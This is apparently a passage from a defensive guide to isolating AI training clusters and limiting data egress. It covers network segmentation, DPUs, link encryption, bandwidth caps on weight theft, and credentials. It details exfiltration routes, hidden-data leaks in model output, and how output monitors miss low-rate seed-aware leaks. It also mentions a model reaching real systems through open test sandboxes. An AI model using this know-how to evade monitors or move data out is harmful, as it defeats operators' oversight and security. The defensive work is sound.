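A virtual LAN (VLAN) is a numbered network inside a physical one. The switch assigns each port a number and delivers traffic only to ports with the same number. VLAN numbers have 12 bits, which allows about 4,000 networks. VXLAN uses 24 bits, enough for about 16 million, and can extend a virtual network across many switches. Switches use the EVPN protocol to track which machine belongs to which virtual network. In *EVPN/VXLAN GPU Backend Fabric*, a design guide from the network equipment maker Juniper, the switches that connect to the servers keep a separate routing table for each tenant (a team or customer sharing the cluster), so one tenant's packets have no route to another's servers. The switch has to look up each destination anyway, so this separation barely slows traffic.

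An intruder with root access, meaning full administrative control of a server, can't change which virtual network (VLAN) the server's port belongs to. The separation fails if someone assigns a port to the wrong tenant, or if an intruder reaches the switches through the management network. It is also weak where one port carries several VLANs and the server chooses the VLAN number for its traffic. It doesn't restrict traffic within a tenant's own network.

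InfiniBand enforces zone boundaries with partition keys. A central program, the subnet manager, gives each port a list of 16-bit keys. Every data packet carries a key, and the receiving card drops the packet if that key is not on its list. Fifteen of the bits identify the partition, and the remaining bit marks the port as a full or limited member. Two limited members cannot communicate with each other, so an operator can let every node use a storage server without connecting the nodes to one another.

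Switches can check partition keys too, but only if the operator turns this on. Otherwise the boundary depends on the servers' network cards, and an intruder with root may be able to alter their settings or firmware. Taking over the subnet manager is worse, because the subnet manager writes the partition key lists. It belongs in the Management zone, with a secret management key that prevents other machines from issuing settings in its place. Linux can also restrict which partition keys a program may use (Wang et al.), although root can lift that restriction.

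### Kubernetes policies and cloud security groups

A Kubernetes network policy lists which containers may communicate. Google Cloud's *Best practices for AI workload security on GKE* recommends denying traffic between containers by default. This works well for experiment trackers and other services on the general access network, but it generally does not protect the fabric. Software on each node enforces the policy, usually in the kernel, and RDMA data bypasses the kernel. Policies also normally apply only to a container's main network interface, while training containers reach the fabric through additional interfaces.

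Even on the general network, Kubernetes accepts network policies without warning when the installed network software does not support them, so nothing enforces them. An intruder with root on a node can also delete that node's rules. Other nodes still apply their own rules to incoming traffic, so operators should write rules for both ends of each connection.

Cloud providers offer security groups, which list the connections allowed to and from a virtual machine. The provider enforces them outside the machine, so someone with root access inside it cannot remove them. However, they are much less precise on the fabric. According to AWS's *Create and attach an Elastic Fabric Adapter to an Amazon EC2 instance*, AWS's fast network adapter, EFA, can bypass the operating system only if it belongs to a security group that allows all traffic to and from the group itself. Two teams that share a group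 therefore have no boundary between them. EFA traffic does stay within one virtual network and one availability zone (a data centre or a cluster of them), according to AWS's *Elastic Fabric Adapter for AI/ML and HPC workloads on Amazon EC2*.

Google's fabric networks allow all traffic in and out by default, according to Google Cloud's *RDMA network profiles*. Google Cloud's *Create and manage firewall rules for RoCE VPC networks* explains that operators can add rules only for incoming traffic. Operators can therefore block a compromised machine's traffic only at the machines receiving it. Google Cloud supports these rules on virtual machines but not on bare-metal instances, which are physical servers that a customer rents whole.

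With either provider, anyone holding a cloud credential that permits editing the rules can open the boundary without breaking into a machine. That permission should belong to a few administrators and never to a training job.

### Programmable network cards

A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processors, memory and operating system. It sits inside the server but can apply rules that the server's administrator cannot change.

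Researchers have studied NVIDIA's BlueField-3 more closely than any other model. Its hardware switch checks packets against a table of rules at 400 Gb/s but can perform only a few kinds of operation, according to *Towards Simple Models of Complex SmartNICs* (2026). Anything more complicated has to go to the card's 16 Arm cores, and *TurboRetry* (2026) notes that this detour adds delay. Rules for fast traffic therefore have to be simple, such as allowing or dropping packets by source and destination.

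Simple rules are enough to give each job its own temporary zone. In a job on 2,000 nodes with eight fabric cards each, every card must accept traffic from 15,999 others. *Towards Simple Models of Complex SmartNICs* estimates from driver limits that BlueField-3 can hold up to 8 million rules, although routing, tenant isolation and monitoring also use that space.

A DPU enforces zone boundaries only if the operator configures it correctly. *SkimROOT* (2025) describes two modes for BlueField-3. In one, the DPU processes all of the server's traffic. In the other, the DPU acts as a separate small server, and traffic can reach the host without that processing. The host can also log in to the card over SSH, so an operator who wants the rules to hold after the host is compromised has to block that access.

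Until recently, many DPUs protected only the general access network, while software on the host configured the fabric cards, so an intruder with root could change the fabric rules. NVIDIA says that BlueField Astra, a design for its Vera Rubin racks, fixes this by connecting the DPU directly to the fabric cards and keeping their settings out of the host's reach. According to NVIDIA's technical blog, the DPU handles 800 Gb/s, while the four fabric links in each server carry 1.6 Tb/s each, so the DPU only installs the rules and the fabric cards enforce them. If NVIDIA's description is accurate, the software that manages the DPUs becomes one of the most sensitive systems in the cluster, because an intruder there could rewrite every boundary at once.

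Independent measurements of how much DPU rules slow down training are hard to find. NVIDIA says BlueField-4 applies firewall rules at up to 800 Gb/s, but a throughput figure gives little indication of added delay. The closest measurement is from Wang and colleagues, whose software checked requests when a program created a queue pair and did not intervene in the data path. This added about 36 microseconds per queue pair and had no measurable effect on bandwidth. A program that created 10,000 queue pairs one after another would start about 0.4 seconds late. Checking a connection once, when it opens, adds far less overhead than checking every packet, but it can't stop misuse of a connection that is already open.

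### What link encryption costs

Encryption protects traffic even if the switches fail to keep tenants apart. If each tenant has its own keys, a server in the wrong virtual network receives only unreadable data. Encryption does not help against an intruder on a node that holds the keys.

MACsec encrypts traffic on each cable and decrypts it at every switch, so a compromised switch can still read it. IPsec can protect data all the way from one network card to another. Both need dedicated hardware at fabric speeds. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes built-in encryption as common in modern network cards, which run at up to 800 Gb/s. MACsec adds up to 32 bytes to each packet, which is less than 1 percent of a packet carrying 4,096 bytes of data but about 9 percent of one carrying 256 bytes. Published measurements of either scheme on a working GPU fabric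 are scarce, so an operator should test them on a real training job.

Better figures exist for the links between GPUs inside one server. Asad and Grunseid (2026) trained models on a server with eight B200 GPUs, with and without confidential computing, in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Confidential computing encrypts data in use so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. It also encrypts NVLink, the direct connection between the GPUs.

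| Model and number format | Time per step, unencrypted | Time per step, encrypted | Slowdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion parameters, mostly 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| About 43 billion parameters, mixture of experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

(A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token.) Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole slowdown to encrypted communication, because computation ran at the same speed. NVLink lost 11 to 18 percent of its bandwidth, and the delay for small transfers rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds.

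A job that spans several servers would probably slow down much more. This mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA, so data must pass through main memory on both machines, over an encrypted path that reached only about 10 gigabytes per second per GPU. That is a tenth of the speed of an 800 Gb/s link, and would lengthen the 2-millisecond exchange in the ring example to about 20 milliseconds. Asad and Grunseid did not measure training across servers. They expect a newer standard, TDISP, to restore the direct path once both GPUs and network cards support it.

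Performance overhead inside the server has fallen quickly. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (January 2025) found that encrypted gradient exchange made training on four GPUs 8.68 times slower on average, or about three times slower after tuning. The comparison with 2026 is rough because the hardware and models differed.

Another idea is to encrypt RDMA traffic inside the switch. In *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026), an experimental version lost too many packets when they carried more than 128 bytes of data. Training packets are many times larger, so this approach is not ready for a training fabric.

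### The Science DMZ

Research networks faced a similar conflict between speed and inspection when laboratories began sending very large data sets to one another. Engineers at ESnet, the US Department of Energy's research network, developed a design known as the Science DMZ. (A DMZ, or demilitarised zone, is a part of a network that sits between the internal systems and the internet.)

The problem was that firewalls designed for many small connections dropped packets when they received one very large one. TCP, the protocol behind most file transfers, treats a lost packet as a sign of congestion and slows down. For traditional versions of TCP, a standard approximation of the maximum speed of one connection is

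speed ≈ 1.22 × segment size ÷ (round-trip time × √loss rate).

With 1,460-byte segments, a 50-millisecond round trip and one packet in 10,000 lost, this gives about 28 megabits per second, however fast the link is. The 60 terabytes of training text mentioned earlier would take more than six months over one such connection, compared with 80 minutes over a 100 Gb/s link at full speed.

The Science DMZ moves traffic inspection out of the data path. Dedicated data-transfer hosts sit near the edge of the network, and nobody reads email or browses the web on them. A router in front of them enforces a short list of allowed addresses and services in hardware. A tap on the cable sends a copy of the traffic to an intrusion-detection system, which can fall behind without slowing the transfer. Other machines continuously test the path for packet loss.

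The main drawback is that the detection system reacts only after the data has gone through. It can make the router block an address, but by then a small file, such as a stolen key, may already have left the network. When transfers are encrypted, it can inspect little more than addresses, times and volumes.

In the worked cluster, this design suits the data-transfer host in the Access zone, which downloads from a known list of suppliers. Copying all the traffic on the accelerator fabric is unrealistic, because the copy would need as much capacity as the fabric. Switches and cards can summarize the traffic instead. Khashab and colleagues collect measurements as often as every 100 microseconds to find slow nodes, and security staff could use the same data as one source of alerts.

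### Two teams on one cluster

Suppose a language team and a vision team share the 120 GPU nodes from the worked example. The language team has 80 and the vision team 40. The operator sets up isolation in three places:

- The switches give each team its own virtual network.
- The network cards limit each job to its own nodes and the shared services.
- The scheduler gives a job whole nodes, chosen only from its team's share.

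An intruder then gains root on one node of a ten-node language job. The table shows how many servers that node can still open a connection to as the operator adds each control.

| Controls in place | Other GPU nodes | Servers in other zones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One shared Training zone | 119 | 74 |
| Separate virtual network for each team | 79 | 74 |
| Network-card rules for each job as well | 9 | 74 |
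| Sandboxes closed to jobs that do not use them | 9 | 38 |

These numbers assume that the controls cover both the fabric and the general access network. If the operator separates only the fabric, the intruder can still reach all 119 other GPU nodes over the general access network. The card rules must also be outside the host's control, or root can remove the restrictions on outgoing traffic.

The nine remaining nodes have to accept the intruder's traffic because they are in the same job. Their cards already give the compromised node access to parts of their memory, so the intruder may be able to read or alter the data the job exchanges. Often the intruder doesn't need to read the other nodes' memory to get the model. Some training methods split the weights among all the GPUs and reassemble each layer on every GPU when it is needed, so the entire model passes through the compromised node in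 every step. The boundaries have protected the vision team's model, but the intruder may still steal the one the language team is training.

The 38 servers in other zones include the file servers. Many shared file systems accept the user identity that a node reports without verifying it, so anyone with root on one node can pose as a member of the vision team and read that team's files. To prevent this, the file servers can require proof of each user's identity, or make each team's directories available only to that team's nodes.

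The scheduler can be an even bigger weakness. In the common Slurm configuration described earlier, every machine holds the same secret file. An intruder with root on any node can read it and use it to submit jobs in the name of a vision researcher. Slurm will start those jobs on the vision team's nodes, where the switches and cards treat them as legitimate. The intruder can therefore reach all 40 vision nodes in two steps, although the table shows none within reach. Giving each team its own scheduler and secret prevents this. Kubernetes usually limits what a node's own credential can do, but an intruder with root can still use the token of any container running on that node.

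Because virtual networks share cables and switches, the intruder can also slow down the other team without reading any of its data. Khashab and colleagues trained a language model on 16 nodes while 16 others sent heavy traffic. On conventional Ethernet, the time per step rose from 735 to 1,180 milliseconds. On Spectrum-X, which their company sells, it stayed at about 668 milliseconds.

### Whole nodes or shared ones

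Allocating whole nodes wastes some hardware. A job that needs three GPUs occupies all eight in a node, and at $2 per GPU-hour the five idle ones cost $10 an hour. Sharing the node avoids that cost, and Juniper's guide describes how to place GPUs in one server on different tenants' networks.

Tenants who share a node usually also share its operating system. If one of them gains root, the other's data and credentials are exposed, even if the switches keep their network traffic separate. The GPUs in a server also have direct links that bypass the network switches, so the operator has to separate those too. This can slow down jobs, because the communication library has a shortcut that sends data through a neighbouring GPU to avoid a longer route across the network, and a job can't use it when that GPU is assigned to another tenant.

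A shared network card is another weak point. Wang and colleagues ran a job that sent data at 91.5 Gb/s, then had a second tenant create 100 queue pairs on the same card. The first job's speed fell to 3.3 Gb/s, although the 100 Gb/s link was less than half full. The new connections had pushed the first job's settings out of the card's small internal memory. SR-IOV, a common way to share a card, presents it as several virtual cards but does not divide that memory. Limits on queue pairs kept the loss below 0.1 percent in their tests. But the software that applies these limits runs inside the tenant's own program, and Wang and colleagues describe it as a way to contain overuse, not as a security boundary.

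Some GPUs can also be shared between users. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides one chip into up to seven parts, each with its own memory and computing units. Time-slicing, in which users take turns on the whole chip, isolates users from each other less well. Either can make sense for notebooks and small tests within one team, but jobs that handle valuable weights should have whole nodes to themselves.

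In the newest systems, giving each tenant separate servers may not be enough to isolate them. NVLink used to connect only the GPUs inside one server, but in a Vera Rubin rack it connects 72 GPUs across 18 servers, at 3.6 terabytes per second per GPU according to NVIDIA. Tenants in the same rack may therefore share a connection that the Ethernet or InfiniBand rules do not cover. To separate them, the operator has to partition NVLink with NVIDIA's management software or give each tenant whole racks.

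## Restricting what can leave the cluster

Segmentation limits where an intruder can go inside the cluster. To steal data, the intruder also needs a way to send it out. Operators can restrict egress, the traffic that leaves a zone or the whole cluster, by limiting which outside addresses machines may contact and how much data they may send. Destination limits hinder any theft over the network, but volume limits protect only large files.

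### Default-deny egress

Most company networks filter incoming connections but let machines inside connect to almost any outside address. Default-deny egress blocks outgoing connections unless a rule allows them. In the worked example, only the package mirror and the data-transfer host may connect to the internet, each to a fixed list of addresses. The safest way to keep the GPU nodes off the internet is to give them no route to it, because a firewall rule is easier to undo by accident. If the operator does use firewall rules, they must cover both IPv4 and IPv6, because a rule written only for IPv4 does not block IPv6 traffic.

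A new cluster can block all outbound traffic by default with little effort. In an older one, jobs usually depend on connections that nobody recorded, such as a licence check or a file that a program downloads each time it starts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives some idea of the work involved. In April 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began a company-wide security effort that included setting its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. It also retired some shared internal services and required internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating. The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and most teams did not return to their earlier projects until early summer.

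Operators should also test the block from the inside. In three of the summer's incidents with AI models, Claude could reach real systems only because someone had mistakenly left internet access open in a third party's test environment. Anthropic concluded that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. By default, it now asks testers to give a sandbox only one outside connection, to the model's own API, and to verify this before every evaluation. Testers should also check what that API can do, because some model APIs will search the web or fetch a page on request, which gives the sandbox web access.

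### Approved proxies

Some jobs need outside services, which they can reach through a proxy, a server that makes requests for other machines and checks each one against a list of allowed destinations. The simplest proxies check only the destination's name, which gives weak protection when many customers share a service. A rule that allows a cloud storage provider's address lets a job write to the company's own storage, but also to storage that a thief has rented from the same provider. Cloud customers can prevent this with policies that name the permitted accounts. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists a similar control that prevents anyone from writing model weights to cloud storage outside the company's perimeter.

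A stricter proxy decrypts each request, inspects it and encrypts it again. NVIDIA describes this arrangement in OpenShell, its software for confining AI agents. The operator can allow requests that read from a service and block those that upload to it, restrict access to particular programs, and log every refusal. Even with uploads blocked, a program can still send out a password by including it in the address of a page it requests. The proxy also has access to every credential that passes through it, so it needs as much protection as the cluster's credential issuer.

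### Name lookup

Before a program connects to a named server, it looks up the server's numerical address through a name server. If the local name server doesn't have the address, it usually forwards the query until it reaches a server that the name's owner controls. A machine with no route to the internet can therefore send short messages to an outsider by hiding them in the names it looks up. At 100 lookups a second, with 150 bytes hidden in each, sending 2 terabytes of weights would take more than four years, but a one-kilobyte key would take seven lookups.

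GPU nodes need only internal names, so their name server should answer those and refuse the rest. In the worked example, the package mirror and the data-transfer host need outside names. Giving those two hosts their own name server, limited to the names on their lists, is better than letting the shared name server in the Control zone forward all lookups, which would give nearly every machine in the cluster a way to send data out.

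### Finding indirect routes

A name server that forwards lookups is an indirect route, a way out through an allowed service that itself has wider network access. Indirect routes are easy to miss in a flow table because each row covers a single connection. An operator can find them by drawing a graph:

1. Draw a node for every service, one for a training job and one for the internet.
2. Draw an arrow from A to B wherever A can put data into B or cause B to send a request.
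3. Mark every service with an arrow to the internet, then every node with an arrow to a marked service, and continue until there is nothing new to mark.

If this process marks the training job, the job has a route out, and the arrows show which services that route passes through. Each arrow must point in the direction data can move, regardless of which side opened the connection. For example, a researcher's laptop opens the connection to a login host, but files can travel back over it, so the graph needs an arrow from the login host to the laptop.

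The table lists routes that are common in the kinds of service the worked example contains.

| Service | How it could send data out for a job | Restriction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Package mirror | Requests a package from a public collection, using a name the job supplied | Download from a fixed list, on a schedule |
| Name server | Forwards lookups to outside servers | Answer internal names only |
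| Experiment tracker | Sends alerts to an outside chat service or web address | Allow only fixed internal recipients |
| Code repository | Copies code to an outside host, or starts a build on a machine with internet access | Turn off outside copies, and build without internet access |
| Scheduler | Emails the user when a job ends, including text from the job | Send standard text to company addresses |
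| Project storage | Holds files that the data-transfer host can read and send on | Let that host add files but not read existing ones |

Data in project storage can also leave through researchers' laptops. This second route is harder to close because researchers need to see their results, and any laptop with access to both the cluster and the web connects the two. The operator can keep checkpoints out of reach of the login hosts, as the worked example does, and limit how much each person may download in a day, but someone could still take out a small file.

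The graph also goes out of date. For example, turning on a chat notification in the experiment tracker takes a minute and may add an arrow to the internet. The operator should therefore repeat the search whenever a service gains an integration or the flow table changes.

### Hardening mirrors and caches

The package mirror deserves the most attention because nearly every job contacts it and it has internet access. Many mirrors are caches that fetch a requested package from the public collection if they don't already hold it. This is convenient, but it lets any job make an internet-connected machine send a request containing text the job chooses. It also lets a job install a malicious package published minutes earlier. Operators should turn off this automatic fetching and use a separate import host that downloads an approved list of packages on a schedule, scans the files and passes them to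 the mirror. The mirror then needs no internet access. In the worked example, the flow-table row for public collections would move to the import host, which no job can contact.

In October 2024, Anthropic published plans to scan all incoming packages so that staff could download only secure ones, and to require provenance metadata, which records where a package came from and how it was built. Waiting a few days before importing a new release also helps, since other users often discover a poisoned package soon after its release. Urgent security fixes need a faster import process.

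Jobs should have read-only access to the mirror. If a job can upload packages, an intruder can replace one that jobs in another zone will install, or store stolen data on the mirror, where a machine with more outbound access can collect it. The mirror's administration page should be on the management network, which jobs cannot reach.

Each zone should have its own mirror instance with its own credentials, so that an intruder who takes over one instance gains nothing in the next zone. The extra disk space is cheap, and the import host can send the same files to every instance. Sandboxes in the worked example need no instance because the Services zone copies packages into them.

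Container images and datasets also need internal copies. Many software libraries download missing files automatically, so jobs need settings that point to these copies. Otherwise, a job may hold hundreds of GPUs idle while it waits for a blocked connection.

### How long a theft would take

Even after all this, some routes out will remain, if only for results and log entries. The operator can still cap how much data leaves. Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, pointed out that model weights are unusual among secrets because they are very large. A low enough limit on total uploads might therefore protect them even if an attacker had completely taken over the servers that run the model. The minimum time for a theft is

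time = size ÷ rate.

The table applies this to the 2 terabytes of weights in a trillion-parameter model and to a one-kilobyte key.

| Outbound rate | 2 TB of weights | Compressed 4 times | Compressed 16 times | 1 KB key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 Gb/s | 40 seconds | 10 seconds | 2.5 seconds | 0.02 microseconds |
| 1 Gb/s | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours | 17 minutes | 8 microseconds |
| 10 Mb/s | 18.5 days | 4.6 days | 28 hours | 0.8 milliseconds |
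| 32 kb/s | 16 years | 4 years | 1 year | 0.25 seconds |

Fourfold compression is already common for running models efficiently. A thief can compress the weights further, because the stolen copy does not have to run well straight away. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports compressing a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per parameter, which it describes as 16-fold compression. After retraining on a billion tokens, about 0.01 percent of the original training data, the model scored 54.9 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, down from 56.5 percent.

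The results for larger models are less certain. A 7-billion-parameter model compressed to about 1.5 bits per parameter fell from 70.5 to 48.5 percent, although Brown and colleagues retrained it on only a twentieth as many tokens. They suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model might compress 160-fold, but they base this on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, not on tests of the restored model. An operator should probably plan for 16-fold compression and treat 100-fold as possible. At 100-fold, the 2 terabytes could leave in 4.4 hours under the 10 Mb/s limit. Training a model to resist compression has helped little so far, making the weights only 3 to 10 percent harder to compress in the same study.

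These times also assume that a single limit covers all outbound traffic. If each of the 120 GPU nodes had its own 10 Mb/s allowance, together they could send 1.2 Gb/s, enough to copy out the uncompressed weights in 3.7 hours. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) gives the example of 10,000 servers that each leak a ten-thousandth of a model before anyone can respond. The limit therefore has to apply to the zone's combined traffic through every exit, including the management network and any backup line.

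A patient thief can instead stay far below the limit. At 10 Mb/s, a zone can send 108 gigabytes a day. If a thief used 1 percent of that, the traffic would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation, and the thief could remove the weights in about 116 days with 16-fold compression. The operator therefore needs to track total traffic over months as well as limit the per-second rate. Rinberg and colleagues note that a model may have lost its value by the time such a slow leak finishes. This commercial argument is weaker for a model whose misuse would still be dangerous a year later.

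Slowing a theft protects the weights only if someone might notice it before it finishes. Brown and colleagues give the thief's chance of success as (1 − p)^T, where p is the chance of detection on any day and T is the number of days the theft takes. If p is 1 percent, a thief succeeds 83 percent of the time over 18.5 days but less than 3 percent of the time over a year. If p is 0.1 percent, even the year-long theft succeeds 69 percent of the time. The formula treats p as constant, but a thief who sends more data each day is probably easier to detect.

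### Anthropic's bandwidth controls

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) is an early public account of a large AI company limiting the flow of data out of the environments that hold its model weights. The company introduced these limits in May 2025, describing them as "preliminary" and more experimental than its other new controls. Its security systems can block traffic when bandwidth use looks unusual. Anthropic expected to get the limits low enough that even an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected.

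More immediately, introducing the limits also required Anthropic to find out what data was leaving its systems and how, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. At the time, it was still working to reduce exceptions and bypasses to its security controls in general. With these limits, even one uncapped route removes the protection they provide everywhere else.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes the controls as slowing the theft of multi-terabyte weights and making it easier to detect, not as preventing it. The controls were still in place in August, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The August risk report itself listed ten controls on weights and redacted caveats on six of them, without identifying which six. Anthropic does not claim that its protections would stop nation-state attackers or sophisticated insiders. None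 of these documents gives a rate, so an outsider cannot calculate how long a theft would take.

In 2025 Anthropic also called the limits a step towards air-gapped networks. In its published roadmap in May 2026, the company was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, but these lacked matching physical security. It also planned to move some systems for running models into isolated environments soon.

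### The SL5 limit

Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to limit how fast data can leave a weight enclave, so that an attacker who controls every computer inside still cannot raise the limit. The limit holds even if nobody notices the theft, so it serves as a backstop if the additional monitoring and steganography checks (searches for hidden messages) fail. Under the draft, each organisation sets the rate based on the size of its models and the attackers it expects.

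The design assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to leave the enclave. If they are not, the draft requires other controls. A training run that reports only measurements easily meets this assumption, because a 32 kb/s limit allows about 346 megabytes a day, enough for nearly 50 jobs at the 7 megabytes per job estimated earlier. But if models in the enclave write 10 billion tokens of text a day for researchers outside, at four bytes per token, the output is 40 gigabytes a day. A limit high enough to allow that would also let out the 2 terabytes of weights in 50 days, or in about 3 days with 16-fold compression.

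Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the legitimate output that leaves the enclave. Data-intensive work such as interpretability can stay inside. The enclave can also summarise results or remove the model's intermediate reasoning before it sends an answer. The most capable models could send out only high-level plans for experiments, which less capable models outside would run.

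*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) proposes compressing the text as well, since text compresses much better than weights. If the 40 gigabytes shrank fivefold, the operator could lower the limit by the same factor, and the compressed weights would take about 16 days to leave the cluster instead of 3. The paper also describes a stricter arrangement, in which the most capable model only answers questions from a less capable one, and each answer is limited to a set number of bits. The less capable model writes the full text for the user.

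A thief can smuggle out model weights much faster in images, audio and video than in text. Brown and colleagues model a thief who controls 200,000 accounts on a public AI service and can hide stolen data in a tenth of its output. Under these assumptions, stealing the uncompressed weights of a 1.8-trillion-parameter model would take about 16 years through text alone. If each account also received one image a day, the theft would take about 118 days. The paper recommends physically separating the language model's servers from those that produce images and audio, so that only the language model's output has to leave the most sensitive zone.

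### Checking model output for hidden data

An enclave that runs a model has to send out the model's answers, and an intruder who controls the server can hide data in their wording. Simple filters look for strings of numbers or for improbable text. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* proposes flagging text that a second language model rates as improbable. Rinberg and colleagues warn that a capable attacker can write messages that look natural enough to pass.

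One proposal is to check a language model's answers by repeating the computation on a trusted server. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token and uses random numbers to choose one. These numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so a trusted server with the same model, prompt and seed should choose the same tokens. Checking an existing answer is faster than writing one because the server can process all its tokens at once.

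Small rounding differences between machines cause occasional mismatches even when nobody is cheating, which leaves a thief some room to hide data. For one 30-billion-parameter model, Rinberg and colleagues estimate that their check leaves a thief less than 0.5 percent of the capacity available without it. On a service that sends out about a terabyte a day, stealing a 1-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

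A check is practical only if it rarely flags honest servers. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, combine weak evidence from many answers and keep the overall chance of a false alarm below 1 percent, however long the monitoring runs, provided the prompts and software stay similar to those used for calibration. They tested four models on simulated streams of 250 answers each. When the attacker did not know the seed, the method raised an alarm in every attack stream, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and in no honest stream. They also tried the earlier rule from Rinberg and colleagues, set to raise an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous, but it missed all of these attacks and raised an alarm in every honest stream.

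Attackers who knew the seed did much better. They could limit their changes to tokens where two choices were almost tied, which is also where honest mismatches occur. On the same 30-billion-parameter model, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues failed to detect a leak of about 0.03 bits per token within 250 answers. At 10 billion tokens a day, releasing 2 terabytes at that rate would take about 144 years, or nine years with 16-fold compression. Checking output can therefore make bulk theft impractical even when it misses the leak. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks real production output against a specific set of weights. While developing it, the company began signing all its internal token traffic, which has caught one rare and harmless error.

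### What the restrictions cost

Restricting outbound traffic most obviously hampers copying checkpoints. A 14-terabyte checkpoint takes about 19 minutes to reach a backup site over a 100 Gb/s link and 130 days at 10 Mb/s. The operator can keep the backup inside the same zone, where it is exposed to the same fire or intruder, or extend the zone to a second site over an encrypted link. Under the SL5 draft, the checkpoint would have to travel on encrypted drives. One or two drives can hold it, and a courier carrying 14 terabytes a day averages 1.3 Gb/s. The drives need custody records and two-person handling because they could be stolen.

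Training across several sites is harder to accommodate because a full exchange of gradients is as large as the weights. For a trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per value, one exchange at 10 Mb/s would take 18.5 days. A limit high enough for regular exchanges would offer the weights little protection. Thiergart and colleagues mention one speculative alternative, in which sites exchange gradients once a day on physical media during reinforcement learning. They also leave open whether encryption could make long-distance links safe enough against a state.

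A limit on outbound traffic also slows dataset imports, because the receiver sends confirmations as packets arrive. If it sends a 60-byte confirmation for every two packets of 1,460 bytes, a 10 Mb/s outbound limit slows the download to about 490 Mb/s, and 60 terabytes of text take more than 11 days. Modern systems often confirm more packets at a time, which reduces the problem. A simpler solution is to download the data to a host outside the capped zone, screen it there and then copy it in.

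Researchers also need the web to read documentation and find code. They can browse on their laptops and bring what they need into the cluster through the repository and the import host, though this involves some waiting. A researcher who waits two days for a small library has a strong reason to look for a way around the rules, so fast approval improves security. AI agents that need the web can often use a stored copy of the relevant pages. Those that need live access should run in a separate zone with no weights, private data or reusable credentials. For evaluations that need the internet, Anthropic works with outside testers to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its assigned task.

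### Why rate limits do not protect credentials

A 10 Mb/s limit on outbound traffic slows the theft of model weights only because the weights are so large. At that rate, a one-kilobyte key leaves in under a millisecond, while 2 terabytes of weights, two billion times larger, take 18.5 days. To make the key take as long, the operator would have to cut all outbound traffic to about one bit every 200 seconds.

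Checking model output has the same weakness. At 0.03 bits per token, the rate that went undetected, leaking a 256-bit key takes about 8,400 tokens, or roughly 30 answers of the average length in that experiment. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that such rates "do not prevent the exfiltration of small secrets".

The intruder may not need to control the server. *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) trained five openly available models to take a 32-bit secret from the prompt and hide it in natural-looking text. A company could run such a model on a machine with no internet access and still leak a secret when it published the model's writing.

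Restricting destinations does more to protect credentials, because a stolen key still has to leave by some route. But a very low-bandwidth route is enough, and each indirect route in the earlier table could carry a key. An insider can also write the key down.

Making a stolen key useless outside the cluster is more effective. Anthropic rejects operations on sensitive resources when the request comes from outside approved network locations, even if the credentials are valid. A rule like this would have stopped METR's thief, whose key worked from anywhere, unless the thief had a machine inside an approved network. An intruder already on a machine in the cluster can still use the key from there, so segmentation also has to limit which services that machine can reach.

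Operators can also keep keys away from the programs that use them. Anthropic asks its evaluation partners to store the model's API key outside the sandbox. A proxy can then add the key to each approved request, so an intruder in the sandbox can use the API through the proxy but cannot copy the key.

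## Issuing short-lived credentials tied to one workload

A proxy can keep a key out of a sandbox, but most training jobs need credentials to read data and save checkpoints. If many jobs share one long-lived key, a thief can use a copy for months, and the logs will look normal because so many machines use that key. If the cluster instead issues each job its own credential that expires after an hour, a thief can use a stolen copy for an hour at most. The credential is also easier to monitor, since any use from outside that job's machines is suspicious.

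### Where secrets collect

Before replacing old credentials, the operator has to find them. In training work they collect in these places:

| Place | How secrets get there | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Environment variables (settings a program receives when it starts) | The job script sets a key, and every program the job starts inherits it | Have the program fetch a credential when it needs one |
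| Notebooks | A researcher types a key into a cell, and the notebook file saves it | Scan notebooks before they enter the repository |
| Home directories | Command-line tools save login tokens there, and every node can often read them | Use tokens that expire within a day |
| Container images | A build step copies in a settings file, which stays in an earlier layer even if a later step deletes it | Scan every layer |
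| Job logs | Programs print their settings or full web requests | Filter logs and limit who can read them |
| Build systems | Builds need keys to fetch code and publish packages | Issue a separate credential for each build |
| Cloud metadata services | An address inside each virtual machine gives credentials to programs that ask | Block containers from reaching it |
| AI agents' session records | Users paste keys into prompts | Remove keys before storing the record |

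The last row, the newest, comes from *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026), which covers about 231,000 recorded sessions with AI security agents. In the typical leak, a user pastes in a whole settings file, including the keys.

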